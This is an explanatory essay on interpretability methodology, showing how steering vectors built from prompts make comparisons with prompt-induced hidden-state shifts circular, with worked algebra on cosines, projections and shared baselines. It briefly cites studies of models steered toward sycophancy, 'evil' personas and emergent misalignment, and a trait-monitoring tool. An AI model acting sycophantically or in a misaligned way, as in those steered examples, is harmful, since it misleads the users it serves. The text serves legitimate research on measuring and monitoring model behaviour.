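# Circularity in comparing steering vectors with the effects of prompts

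## What is being compared: prompt-induced shifts and steering vectors

Two common ways to change a language model's behavior without retraining it are prompting and activation steering. In prompting, a user gives the model an instruction. In activation steering, an engineer adds a vector of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. Researchers often compare the two and report that a prompt shifts the model's internal state in the same direction as the vector. Whether this finding is informative depends on how the vector was made, because researchers make many steering vectors from the same prompts they later compare them with.

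### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes one vector per token, called the hidden state or activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta often used in this work, the vector has 4,096 entries.

A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes something from it and adds the result. The hidden state after layer ℓ is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added, a running sum that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream into another's, while small feed-forward networks, or MLPs, transform each token's vector separately. In the notation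 of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with k running over the layers from 1 to ℓ:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k)

Attention is the only one of these terms that carries information from an instruction to other tokens, and in these models it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. An instruction at the start of a prompt can therefore change the hidden state of every token in the question and the answer, but an instruction placed after the question doesn't change the hidden states of the question's tokens.

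A hidden state is identified by its layer and token position, and a fair comparison holds both fixed. Choosing the position takes some thought in chat models because the software wraps the user's text in a chat template, which adds tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The number of these tokens differs between models, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that this can change which position is best for extracting a vector. Template tokens are convenient, however, because they stay the same whatever the question is.

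### The shift and the vector

Write h(x) for the hidden state of some token when the model reads question x alone, and h(p, x) for the hidden state of that same token, at the same layer, when instruction p is also in the context. The prompt-induced shift is the difference:

δ(p, x) = h(p, x) − h(x)

"That same token" becomes ambiguous once the model starts to answer, because the model writes a different answer with the instruction than without it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) take the answer the model wrote with the instruction and run that fixed text through the model again without the instruction, so the subtraction compares identical words in two contexts. They also distinguish the effect accumulated by layer ℓ from the part that layer ℓ itself contributes; δ as defined here is the accumulated effect.

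Steering replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. Engineers usually add the same αv at every token. The most common way to compute v is the difference in means, which is the average hidden state over inputs that show the behaviour minus the average over a contrasting set.

As an example, suppose a toy model has hidden states with two entries. Let p be the prompt "be sycophantic", meaning "tell users what they want to hear", and consider two questions.

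| | h(x) | h(p, x) | δ(p, x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Question 2 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Mean | (2, 1.5) | (4, 3.5) | (2, 2) |

The difference in means is (4, 3.5) − (2, 1.5) = (2, 2), which is also the mean of the two shifts. The difference in means always equals the mean shift when both means are taken over the same questions. Steering question 1 with α = 0.5 moves its hidden state from (1, 2) to (2, 3).

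Many recipes subtract the state under a contrasting instruction n, such as "be honest", instead of the unprompted state h(x). In that case h(x) cancels, and v is the average of δ(p, x) − δ(n, x), which still consists only of prompt-induced shifts.

### Cosine similarity and projection

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For question 1's shift and the steering vector, it is (3×2 + 1×2) / (√10 × √8), or about 0.89, and it is the same for question 2.

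Projection divides the dot product by the length of v only, so it measures how far a vector extends along v's direction. Question 1's shift has a projection of 8 / √8 = 2.83. Doubling that shift to (6, 2) leaves the cosine at 0.89 but raises the projection to 5.66. Some authors divide by the length of v, but Barez and colleagues give the dot product itself as the projection onto a refusal direction, which would be 8 for Question 1's original shift. Projections reported in different papers may therefore be on different scales.

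It also matters whether the steering vector is compared with a shift or with a raw hidden state. Question 1's state before any instruction, (1, 2), already has a cosine of 0.95 with v, higher than that of the shift caused by the sycophancy instruction, because the toy model's states lie in that part of the plane. A high cosine between raw hidden states and a steering vector may therefore have little to do with the prompt. Projections are easier to correct, because subtracting the projection without the instruction (2.12) from the projection with it (4.95) gives the projection of the shift (2.83). Cosines cannot be corrected this way.

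A two-dimensional picture is also misleading because unrelated vectors in a plane often have large cosines. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in absolute value, so a measured cosine of 0.3 looks very large. But comparing it with random directions makes sense only if the two vectors are not already linked, and in this field they usually are.

### Why anyone wants to know

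One reason to compare the two is to explain how prompting works. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats steering vectors and demonstrations in the prompt as two ways to raise the probability that a model gives to a concept, such as a persona. In this account, demonstrations supply evidence, steering changes the prior, and the two effects add in log odds. The paper fits the account to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five persona datasets. The account's predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual answer probabilities.

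That evidence is about answers and doesn't measure the angles between vectors, and their account assumes the geometry. In the theory behind this assumption, all directions that make a concept more probable are parallel, given certain conditions. If that is right, a vector from a sycophancy instruction should be parallel to a sycophancy vector from any other source, though this prediction could turn out false.

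Another motive is to replace prompts, since a fixed instruction takes computation on every call and a vector would take less. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress an instruction's hidden states into one vector, which they then wrote over a placeholder token in a prompt that no longer contained the instruction. (This overwrites a hidden state instead of adding to one, but the aim is the same.) On new wordings of eight kinds of task from the training set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 85.4% with the vector, 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with neither. The gap was wider on three kinds of task that the network had not trained on, where the model scored 63.0% with the vector and 95.0% with the full instruction.

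In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's hidden state can exactly reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on the output of a single attention head. They construct the vector for this change from the prompt token's own hidden state, so the match at the point of construction is by design. The more informative result is that the same vector also works for a limited family of other states, and that outside this family the bound on the error grows with distance.

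According to Heyman and Vandeputte, prompting would amount to ordinary steering only if the shifts at all tokens lay along one direction and had equal length. The equal-length condition fails in Llama-3.2-3B, where a sycophancy instruction moves some tokens a long way and others hardly at all. Claims about a shared direction concern the first condition.

Steering vectors can also be used for monitoring. If a known direction represents sycophancy, projecting a prompt's hidden state onto it could show how sycophantic the prompt will make the model before it generates any text. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a tool that does this for people designing their own chatbots. It projects the hidden state of the system prompt's last token onto vectors for eight traits, each computed from answers that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave under opposing system prompts. To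 check the scores, they had another model, Claude Haiku, write system prompts for each trait at five levels of intensity. The fit between requested level and score was strong for five traits (R² from 0.73 to 0.90), moderate for sycophancy (about 0.56) and weak for hallucination (0.34).

Those figures show that the scores follow what a system prompt requests. They show less about how the chatbot will then behave, because the target was the requested level rather than the chatbot's behavior. Claude Haiku had also written the opposing prompts used to make the vectors, and Karny and colleagues picked the layer with the best fit. The tool could still be useful, but a good part of the agreement may come from one model's habits in writing system prompts.

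### Where the comparison turns circular

In the sycophancy example, a researcher runs a few hundred questions with and without the instruction, averages the shifts, and calls the result the sycophancy vector. Adding the vector makes the model's answers more flattering. The researcher then measures δ(p, x) to learn how the instruction has its effect, finds that it points along the sycophancy vector, and concludes that the instruction works by moving the model in its sycophancy direction.

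The last step is uninformative because v is the average of those shifts, and an average tends to resemble the vectors that went into it. In the toy example, the two shifts have a cosine of only 0.6 with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.89 with v because it supplied half of v. The cosines would be the same if v had nothing to do with sycophancy and only captured how the model reacts to a short imperative sentence.

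In published work, the circularity tends to be less direct and harder to see. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) computes vectors for up to 53 traits per model, including sycophancy. For each trait, it averages hidden states over answers written under an instruction to show the trait, then subtracts the average for answers written under an instruction to avoid it. The paper uses these vectors to map which traits steering can amplify, which is a good use. It would be circular to take the sycophancy vector and present its similarity to the effect of a sycophancy prompt as a discovery about prompts.

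Some of the imaginary researcher's findings still hold. Adding the vector changed the model's answers, and that test could have failed. The size of the cosine is also somewhat informative, because shifts scattered in all directions would have low cosines with their average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the cosine between individual activation differences and their average to measure how well one direction represents them all. But the researcher cannot claim that the instruction uses a direction the model would have had without it.

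To support that claim, the vector has to be computed another way, for example by fine-tuning. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes feeding identical prompts to a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned copy of it, then averaging the differences in hidden states. Because both models receive the same prompts, the difference doesn't come from adding a behavioural instruction. The paper studies misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training into other domains, but the same method would work for sycophancy. One could fine-tune a copy on flattering answers, compute the vector, and test whether the prompt "be sycophantic" shifts the base model's hidden states in the same direction, which the subtraction does not guarantee.

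An instruction and a steering vector can have different effects in practice. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples of "evil" answers when the word appeared in its system prompt, so Zeng and colleagues had no positive examples from which to compute a vector. Adding a vector from a fine-tuned variant to the original model still brought out the trait. A reworded instruction is an intermediate case, because it removes the shared words but keeps the shared request and whatever shift any instruction would cause.

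The first step is to identify what the vector and the prompt have in common, which may include instructions, questions, templates, subtracted baselines and token positions. The second is to calculate how much agreement that overlap would produce alone, since a cosine of 0.8 is poor evidence if the construction already guarantees 0.75. The third is to remove as much of the overlap as the data allow, by using new wordings or a vector from another source. The agreement that remains is the part worth testing, both token by token and against the model's behavior.

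## Tracing what the vector and the prompt have in common

A paper's methods section usually gives enough detail to list what a steering vector shares with a prompt. For a difference-in-means vector, the reader needs to know what text went into each of the two sets, which token the researchers read the hidden states from, and which inputs they discarded.

The subtracted set needs the closest look. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes subtracting the opposite of a property, such as negative sentiment, from subtracting its absence, represented by a neutral reference. Neither choice determines where the inputs came from. The set for positive sentiment could contain film reviews written by people, or answers the model wrote after being instructed to be positive. Only the instruction would add a prompt-induced shift to the vector.

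### Contrasts between two texts

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of short texts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the shorter text until both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and subtract one set of hidden states from the other at a single layer, position by position. They multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the hidden states of the user's prompt. They tune both the layer and the coefficient.

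The user's question plays no part in making the vector from "Love" and "Hate". The vector also isn't a prompt-induced shift, δ(p, x), which compares the same token in two contexts. "Love" and "Hate" are different tokens, and their vectors differ before any layer has run. But some of the texts used to make steering vectors could also serve as prompts. Turner and colleagues contrast "I talk about weddings constantly" with its negation. If someone put that sentence in front of a question and compared the resulting shift with the wedding vector, the same sentence would have been used to produce both.

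Contrastive activation addition (CAA) replaces the single pair with hundreds of multiple-choice questions. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used questions with two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behavior they want to steer. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They append the letter of the matching answer to one copy of the question and the other letter to a second copy, read the hidden state at the letter, subtract, and average over the questions:

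v = mean [ h(question, matching letter) − h(question, opposite letter) ]

Neither side contains a behavioral instruction, and the model doesn't write anything because the dataset supplies both answers. The method has its own weakness because the two tokens differ. Panickssery and colleagues note that the hidden states always separate by letter, so averaging cancels out the letter's effect only if the matching answer is A about as often as it is B.

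A separate experiment on behavior did use system prompts. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer (the one that accepts correction) was 0.57 without a system prompt or the vector, 0.79 with a system prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. These results don't show whether the prompt and the vector act along the same direction. Comparing the two directions would be a fair test, though, because the system prompt wasn't used to make the vector.

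Liu and colleagues (2023) originally computed in-context vectors by contrasting the two texts inside each demonstration. The name can mislead, because in-context learning means picking up a task from demonstrations in the prompt, which suggests that the vector captures the difference that demonstrations make. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) followed the original method closely for detoxification, where each pair consists of a toxic sentence and a respectful rewriting. The method takes the principal direction of the differences between paired texts, meaning the single direction that captures most of them, and adds it at every layer and every token.

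The layout of the pairs can greatly affect how well a vector works. When Brumley and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat capitalize words, a vector from plain pairs gave 25.9% accuracy, slightly below the 28.8% without steering. Accuracy rose to 66.5% when they rewrote each pair in the test's question-and-answer format, with random words as the wrong answer. So the pairs used to make a vector can share a template with a prompt even when they share no sentences with it.

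### Vectors made from demonstrations

Two other recipes do put demonstrations in the prompt, but they subtract nothing. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) describes one of them. The model reads a few demonstrations, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". The task vector is the hidden state of the last arrow at a layer chosen using a development set. The researchers then run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the arrow's hidden state with the task vector. Across 18 tasks, this kept roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy the model reached with demonstrations in its prompt.

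That result could have been different. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes it part of the definition, counting a task vector as formed only if inserting it brings the model close to its accuracy with demonstrations and above its accuracy without them. But the vector is a raw hidden state, h(p, x′) for a dummy query x′, so it includes whatever is present at an arrow token in any prompt. This makes its cosine with a shift hard to interpret.

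A task vector can also point in a very different direction from the shift that demonstrations cause. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) computed both for a task in which a model tracks a walk through a graph. The shift, measured as the mean difference between hidden states with and without demonstrations, was nearly perpendicular to a task vector built using Hendel and colleagues' definition. Token position may explain part of this difference, because the paper measures the shift at the tokens that name points on the graph but takes the task vector from the line break before the answer.

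Function vectors, from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, use the outputs of attention heads in place of whole hidden states. The researchers collect prompts with demonstrations of a task and keep those for which the model ranks the right answer highest. For each head, they average its output at the last token. To find the heads that matter, they run the model on prompts with shuffled labels, where "hot" might be paired with the opposite of some other word, and replace one head's output at a time with its average from the good prompts. The heads that do most to restore the right answer across tasks form a set A (ten heads in the model GPT-J), and the function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs:

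v_t = Σ ā_t, summed over the heads in A

The shuffled prompts serve only to select heads and are not subtracted as a baseline. Selecting heads makes the resulting vector more effective. Given a query with no demonstrations, GPT-J had an average accuracy of 5.5% on six tasks. Adding the average hidden state from the demonstration prompts raised it to 9.5%, and adding the function vector raised it to 57.5%.

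A function vector depends on the demonstrations even though it is computed without a subtraction. A hidden state is a running sum, so h(p, x) includes the outputs of these heads from their layers onward. Comparing a function vector with the shift from the same demonstrations therefore means comparing a sum with some of its own terms.

### Recipes that use an instruction

The recipe in Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, really does subtract "without the prompt" from "with it". They pair a base query, such as a request for facts about Lionel Messi, with the same query plus an instruction to answer in valid JSON, a data format. At the last token of the input they subtract the first hidden state from the second, and they average over many queries. In the notation used so far:

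v = mean δ(p, x)

This is the mean prompt-induced shift with nothing added. They then scale v to length 1, which gives the steering direction u.

It helps to check whether both runs end on the same token, as they do when a chat template closes the input. Without a template, one run ends on the query's last word and the other on the instruction's, so the vector includes the difference between those two words.

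Stolfo and colleagues also set the steering strength from prompted runs. For format instructions, they first compute z̄, the average projection onto u of hidden states with the instruction present. For a new hidden state h, they add c·u with c = z̄ − h·u. Because u has length 1, the steered state's projection is h·u + c = z̄. If a later analysis found that steered and prompted hidden states have the same average projection onto u, that result would follow from how c was chosen.

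To avoid leakage in the behavioral test, the vectors were computed and the layers chosen on a separate set of synthetic prompts. When the prompt contained no instruction, steering raised compliance with format instructions from about 10% to about 30%. The split protects that result from leakage, but the vector is derived from the instruction and so still depends on it.

Persona vectors come from Chen and colleagues (2025), and later papers follow their method closely. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) applies it to seven traits. Each trait has five system prompts that ask for it, five that ask for its opposite, and 20 questions likely to bring it out. The model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the answers for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only those that score at least 50 out of 100 on both. They average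 the hidden states over all tokens of each remaining answer, then average over the answers for each kind of prompt, and subtract the average for the opposite prompts from the average for the trait prompts.

So the persona recipe subtracts activations under the opposite instruction, not those of the unprompted model. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) restates the recipe with the pair "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". The subtraction can partly cancel effects that any system prompt would have, while effects specific to the two requests remain.

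Averaging over answers brings in something else. The unprompted hidden state no longer cancels, because the model wrote one answer r⁺ under the positive prompt p and another answer r⁻ under the negative prompt n. For a question q, the vector splits into these parts:

v = mean δ(p, q r⁺) − mean δ(n, q r⁻) + [ mean h(q, r⁺) − mean h(q, r⁻) ]

The bracket is the difference between the two sets of answers when the model reads them with no system prompt. It resembles what CAA measures, except that the instructions determined the answers' content. Anyone who has the saved answers can compute it by running them through the model again without the system prompts, much as Heyman and Vandeputte do. If the bracket made up most of the vector, a comparison with the system prompt would be less circular than it appears from the recipe. Papers that use persona vectors could easily report how much of the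 vector comes from the bracket.

### The same name for different recipes

The original papers show what the names first meant. Later papers use the names more loosely, and some apply a name to a prompted-minus-unprompted difference when the vector it first referred to was not one.

*Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) cites Hendel and colleagues but defines a task vector as the final-token hidden state with the task information minus the state with the query alone, averaged over queries. The task information can be an instruction or a set of demonstrations. Stolfo and colleagues use the same subtraction under a different name. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) also subtracts a run without demonstrations from a run with them, and presents the result as the vision-language counterpart of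 a task or function vector.

The meaning of "function vector" has changed even more. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) defines it as the average hidden state over 15 prompts with demonstrations minus the average over 15 prompts without any. Nadaf describes this as the standard form of CAA, applied in the setting of Todd and colleagues. But the original CAA contrasts two answers, not prompts with and without demonstrations, and the original function vectors involve no subtraction. The new definition suits Nadaf's test of whether vectors steer across differently worded templates, but it would be a poor choice for testing whether demonstrations move the model along an independent task direction.

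Contrastive activation addition (CAA) now covers several ways of constructing a vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses the original method, which appends a complete positive or negative answer and reads the hidden state at the token that carries it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, average over 200 pairs of examples that show a high and a low level of a personality trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, say they construct persona vectors by CAA, but they use opposing instructions to produce the positive and negative answers. When a paper compares CAA vectors with prompts, readers therefore still have to find out what was subtracted to make the vectors.

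### What can overlap

Suppose a researcher asks whether a system prompt moves a model along a sycophancy vector. The prompt, p, is "Agree with their opinions and tell them what they want to hear", the main part of an instruction that Wu and Henriksson list for this trait. The researcher measures δ(p, x) on 20 open-ended questions, at the last template token before the answer. The baseline is the model without a system prompt.

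The table compares that shift with three possible vectors. The first is a prompted-minus-unprompted difference, computed from p and the same 20 questions using the method of Stolfo and colleagues. The second is a persona vector computed from the same questions, with p as one of its five positive prompts. The third is the original CAA vector.

| What the two sides may share | Prompted minus unprompted | Persona vector | Original CAA vector |
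|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction text | Yes, all of it | Yes, as one of five positive prompts | No |
| Questions | Yes | Yes | No, it uses multiple-choice questions |
| Template | Yes | Yes | Partly: the user's turn, but no system prompt |
| Demonstrations | None on either side | None on either side | None on either side |
| Token position | Yes | No, it averages over answer tokens | No, it uses the answer letter |
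| Baseline activations | Yes, the same unprompted states | No, it subtracts the negative prompts' states | No, it subtracts the opposite answer's states |
| Generated response text | None | Only in the vector, but written partly under p | None, the dataset supplies the answers |
| Judge filter | None | Only in the vector; it favors prompts that worked | None |
| Layer choice | By steering success with the same instruction | Fixed near the middle of the model | By steering success on multiple-choice questions |

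The comparison is fully circular for the first column of vectors, since the vector is the average of the shifts being measured. In the CAA column, by contrast, the vector and the prompt share little beyond part of a template, so a high cosine would be a real finding.

The persona column is harder to assess. With five positive prompts and the same number of answers from each, p supplies a fifth of the positive average. The judge's filter can change that share. If all 20 answers under p pass, but only five pass under each of the other four prompts, p supplies 20 of the 40 answers, or half. Papers tend to report the filter's threshold, but readers need the number of answers that passed for each prompt.

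Layer choice can matter in any column, since the researcher normally measures the shift at the layer the vector came from. Karny and colleagues chose the layer where prompts and vector agreed best, which is more of a problem than choosing a layer because the vector steers well there.

Comparing the two lists of prompts can miss some overlaps. In *PERSONA* (2026), an automated pipeline generates the opposing system prompts, the questions and the scoring rubric from a description of a trait. If a researcher asks the same pipeline for a new test prompt, the wording will differ, but the prompt will come from the same description and the same model. A prompt written by someone who has seen only the trait's name would be a better test.

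Shared baselines are also easy to overlook, because subtracting one looks like a precaution. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) runs a model on about 950 situations involving social pressure, under three sycophantic personas and a neutral one. Raw hidden states for two personas in the same situation have a cosine of about 0.99, so the paper subtracts the neutral persona's hidden state from each of the others. This removes the situation's contribution, as intended, but every resulting vector now contains the same subtracted state, which alone can make the vectors similar.

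The list can be applied to a published comparison in Sun and Zhang's study of altruism. They gave Qwen 2.5-7B 50 moral dilemmas, using five prefixes that asked for altruistic answers and five that asked for self-interested ones. From the answers a judge accepted, they computed a persona vector at layer 20. They then had the model play economic games under five positive prefixes, five negative prefixes and no prefix, and projected its hidden states onto the vector. Under the heading "Prompts leave signatures in activation space", they report that positive prefixes gave larger projections than negative ones.

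The paper lists only one set of ten altruism prefixes, so the games very probably used the same ones that produced the vector. The layer and the averaging over answer tokens were also the same, and GPT-4.1-mini both filtered the original answers and rated the new ones. The difference between positive and negative prefixes is therefore close to what one would expect from how the vector was built. However, the questions changed from dilemmas to games, so the result shows that the prefixes' effect carries over to a new setting.

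Another of Sun and Zhang's findings depends less on how the vector was constructed. Without any prefix, the model's projections were about as low as with the self-interested prefixes. They did not use the unprompted model to make the vector, so its projections could have fallen midway between the self-interested and altruistic ones, or close to the altruistic ones. They suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may not lie on the same axis as altruism.

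Even when a vector has little overlap with a prompt, a low cosine between the vector and the prompt's shift means little unless the vector steers the model as intended. In Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice test on Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to raise it, while a system prompt raised it to 0.67. If that prompt's shift were nearly perpendicular to the vector, the most likely explanation would be that the vector is a poor one for this model and test.

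## How much agreement the construction guarantees

Simple algebra shows how much agreement each kind of overlap produces on its own. Some overlaps add almost no agreement, while others give cosines above 0.9 even when the vector contains nothing of the trait it is named after.

### A mean compared with its own terms

Suppose a researcher measures the shifts δ_1 to δ_n on n questions and takes their mean as the steering vector v, as Stolfo and colleagues do. Averaging the same shifts again and comparing the result with v gives a cosine of exactly 1. A less obvious version of the same mistake is to project each shift onto v and report the average. Writing ‖v‖ for the length of v:

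average projection = (1/n) Σ (δ_i · v) / ‖v‖ = (v · v) / ‖v‖ = ‖v‖

The average projection of the shifts on their own mean, v, equals the length of v, so it is positive even when the shifts are pure noise. Prompted hidden states therefore lie further along v than unprompted ones by ‖v‖ on average, and a figure showing the two groups side by side would look much the same for an instruction about commas.

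To see how large the effect is, let every shift be noise of length L in a random direction. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so almost all of δ_i · v comes from the copy of δ_i inside v, which contributes L²/n. The noise partly averages out, leaving v with a length of about L/√n. Therefore:

cos(δ_i, v) ≈ (L²/n) / (L × L/√n) = 1/√n

With 20 questions, the agreement is 0.22 even though the data contain no signal. This is about fourteen times the 0.016 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

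Real shifts usually have something in common. If they all have the same length and an average cosine of c with one another, their average cosine with the mean v is √(c + (1 − c)/n). For the toy example's two sycophancy shifts, where c is 0.6, this gives √0.8 = 0.89, as before. The term (1 − c)/n arises because each shift is included in the average, and it shrinks as n grows. The cosine then approaches √c, so in a large set, shifts with an average cosine of 0.3 with one another have an average cosine of about 0.55 with their mean. The increase comes from averaging out noise, which is not circular. But both numbers describe the same data, so a paper should make clear which one it reports.

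The correction is to compare each shift with the mean of the others:

v_(−i) = (n v − δ_i) / (n − 1)

The correction lowers the expected cosine for noise from 1/√n to 0. In the toy example, it lowers the cosine from 0.89 to 0.6, which is the cosine between the two shifts. It requires no new data or further model runs.

With a few hundred examples, including each one in the mean it is compared with hardly changes the cosines. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares 250 activation differences with their own mean for each of 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. If the differences were pure noise, their cosines with that mean would average about 0.06. The cosines were high for the six datasets where steering worked best, while for the six where it worked worst, many differences were widely scattered or even perpendicular to the mean. Reusing the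 data can't explain that pattern, particularly as the thesis measured steering on 500 other prompts per dataset.

The thesis also measures how well the two sets of activations separate along v, and reusing activations affects this measure far more. The measure, d′, is the gap between the two sets' average projections divided by their standard deviation. The thesis projects the same activations it used to compute v, so the gap is ‖v‖. If the activations were pure noise, with 4,096 independent entries of standard deviation 1, the difference between two means of 250 would have a length of √(4,096 × 2/250), or about 5.7. The projections within each set would still have a standard deviation of about 1, so the two sets would appear almost perfectly separated. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, which lowers d′, but not to zero. With 100 equally important directions, noise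 would give a d′ of 0.9.

Comparing d′ across the 36 datasets is still reasonable, since every vector came from the same number of pairs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that the average cosine between activation differences predicts both steering success and d′. The average cosine might not have predicted steering success, but its link with d′ is less surprising because both rise when the differences point the same way.

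Overlapping samples cause a similar problem when researchers check whether they have collected enough data. The thesis computed vectors from random subsets of up to 150 pairs and compared them with a reference vector from 500 pairs, which included the subsets. If the shifts were pure noise, the mean of m of them would have a cosine of √(m/N) with the mean of all N, or 0.55 for 150 out of 500. Most datasets exceeded 0.95, which noise alone can't explain. But the overlap still raises the cosine. If each shift were a shared signal plus independent noise, a 150-pair vector with a cosine of 0.95 to this reference would have a cosine of about 0.91 to a reference made from 500 different pairs.

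### Two differences with one baseline

Subtracting a baseline is usually right, because raw states can agree just because they share that baseline. Biologists have the same problem with models that predict how cells respond to a genetic change. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), predicted and measured gene activity correlated at 0.977 on one dataset, mainly because both profiles included the activity of an untreated cell. Subtracting the untreated profile from both reduced the correlation to 0.076. (A correlation is a cosine computed after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries.) Hidden states also have a shared baseline, which is why two sycophantic personas in *Gotta Catch them all* had a raw cosine of 0.99.

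But subtraction can also create agreement. Let A, B and C be independent noise vectors of length L, and compare A − C with B − C:

(A − C) · (B − C) = A·B − A·C − C·B + C·C ≈ L²

The first three terms are close to zero, so the dot product is about L². Each difference has a squared length of about 2L², so the cosine is about L²/2L² = 0.5. All of this agreement comes from C, since A and B have nothing in common. With separate baselines, A − C and B − D, every term is close to zero, and so is the cosine.

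Medical statisticians know this correlation from trials that test several treatments against one control group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* (Kudenchuk and Hallstrom, 2008) gives the general formula. If the control group is k times the size of each treatment group, any two comparisons with the control correlate at 1/(1 + k). The correlation is 0.5 when the groups are equal in size and 0.2 when the control group is four times as large.

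Kudenchuk and Hallstrom applied the idea to a heart-failure trial that compared a drug and an implanted defibrillator with the same placebo group. The defibrillator reduced deaths by 23% overall and the drug had no significant effect, yet the two treatments' results had a correlation of 0.92 across seven subgroups of patients. The expected correlation from sharing a placebo group was about 0.55. They conclude that chance variation among the placebo patients probably produced the odd subgroup results, including an apparent lack of benefit from defibrillators in sicker patients. Their advice is to suspect the control group first when two very different treatments both seem to work in the same subgroup. This is sound, although the evidence from seven subgroups is thin (p = 0.052 for a correlation that far above 0.55).

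How much a shared baseline raises the cosine between two steering vectors depends on what the baseline contains. If a researcher subtracts the unprompted state h(x) for the same question, there may be no problem, because h(x) cancels and leaves only the shift caused by the prompt. The problem arises when the baseline contains something that the other two states lack. For example, the neutral prompt "You are a helpful assistant" is also an instruction and causes its own shift, δ_N. Subtracting this baseline from personas A and B gives δ_A − δ_N and δ_B − δ_N, which have a cosine of 0.5 if the three shifts are perpendicular and equally long. Averaging over more questions doesn't reduce this cosine, because δ_N is a stable effect of the neutral prompt. A researcher can fix this by writing two neutral prompts and using one for each persona.

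A shared baseline can also produce negative agreement. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study that groups neurons by their activity before a treatment and finds that the less active ones became more active. In the notation above, this compares C with A − C, whose cosine for noise is −1/√2, or −0.71. A steering study could make the same mistake by sampling one unprompted answer per question and reporting that a prompt has the most effect on the questions with the lowest starting projections. Some of those projections were low by chance, and the next answer would have scored higher with or without the prompt. A study can avoid this by sampling two unprompted answers per question, using one to sort the questions and the other to measure the change.

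Another kind of agreement remains even when the baseline is measured perfectly. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines why complicated models of gene experiments often scored worse than a trivial one that predicts the same average response for every gene. The score measured each response as a difference from untreated cells, and disturbing different genes changes cells in many of the same ways. The trivial model's score rose with the size of this common difference, both in 10,000 simulated datasets (r = 0.54) and when the researchers added or removed such a difference in two real datasets (r = 0.63 and 0.58). Using more untreated cells reduced the effect, with diminishing returns beyond about 1,000, but could not eliminate it.

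Different instructions share an effect, as disturbed genes do. A system prompt about sycophancy and one about commas both put the model in a state of having a system prompt, which the unprompted baseline lacks. Mejia and colleagues measured every response from the average of all disturbed cells. For instructions, we can similarly subtract the average state under many unrelated instructions. If k instructions have unrelated effects, subtracting their mean gives each pair a cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five instructions and −0.05 for 21, so the average should cover many instructions to keep this side effect small.

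### A shift in four parts

These effects combine in any real comparison, so it helps to work through one with invented numbers. Suppose a prompt-induced shift consists of four perpendicular parts:

- a trait part of length 1, which any instruction asking for sycophancy would cause
- a generic instruction part of length 2, which any instruction at all would cause
- a wording part of length 2, which is specific to the way this prompt is phrased
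- noise of length 6, which differs from question to question

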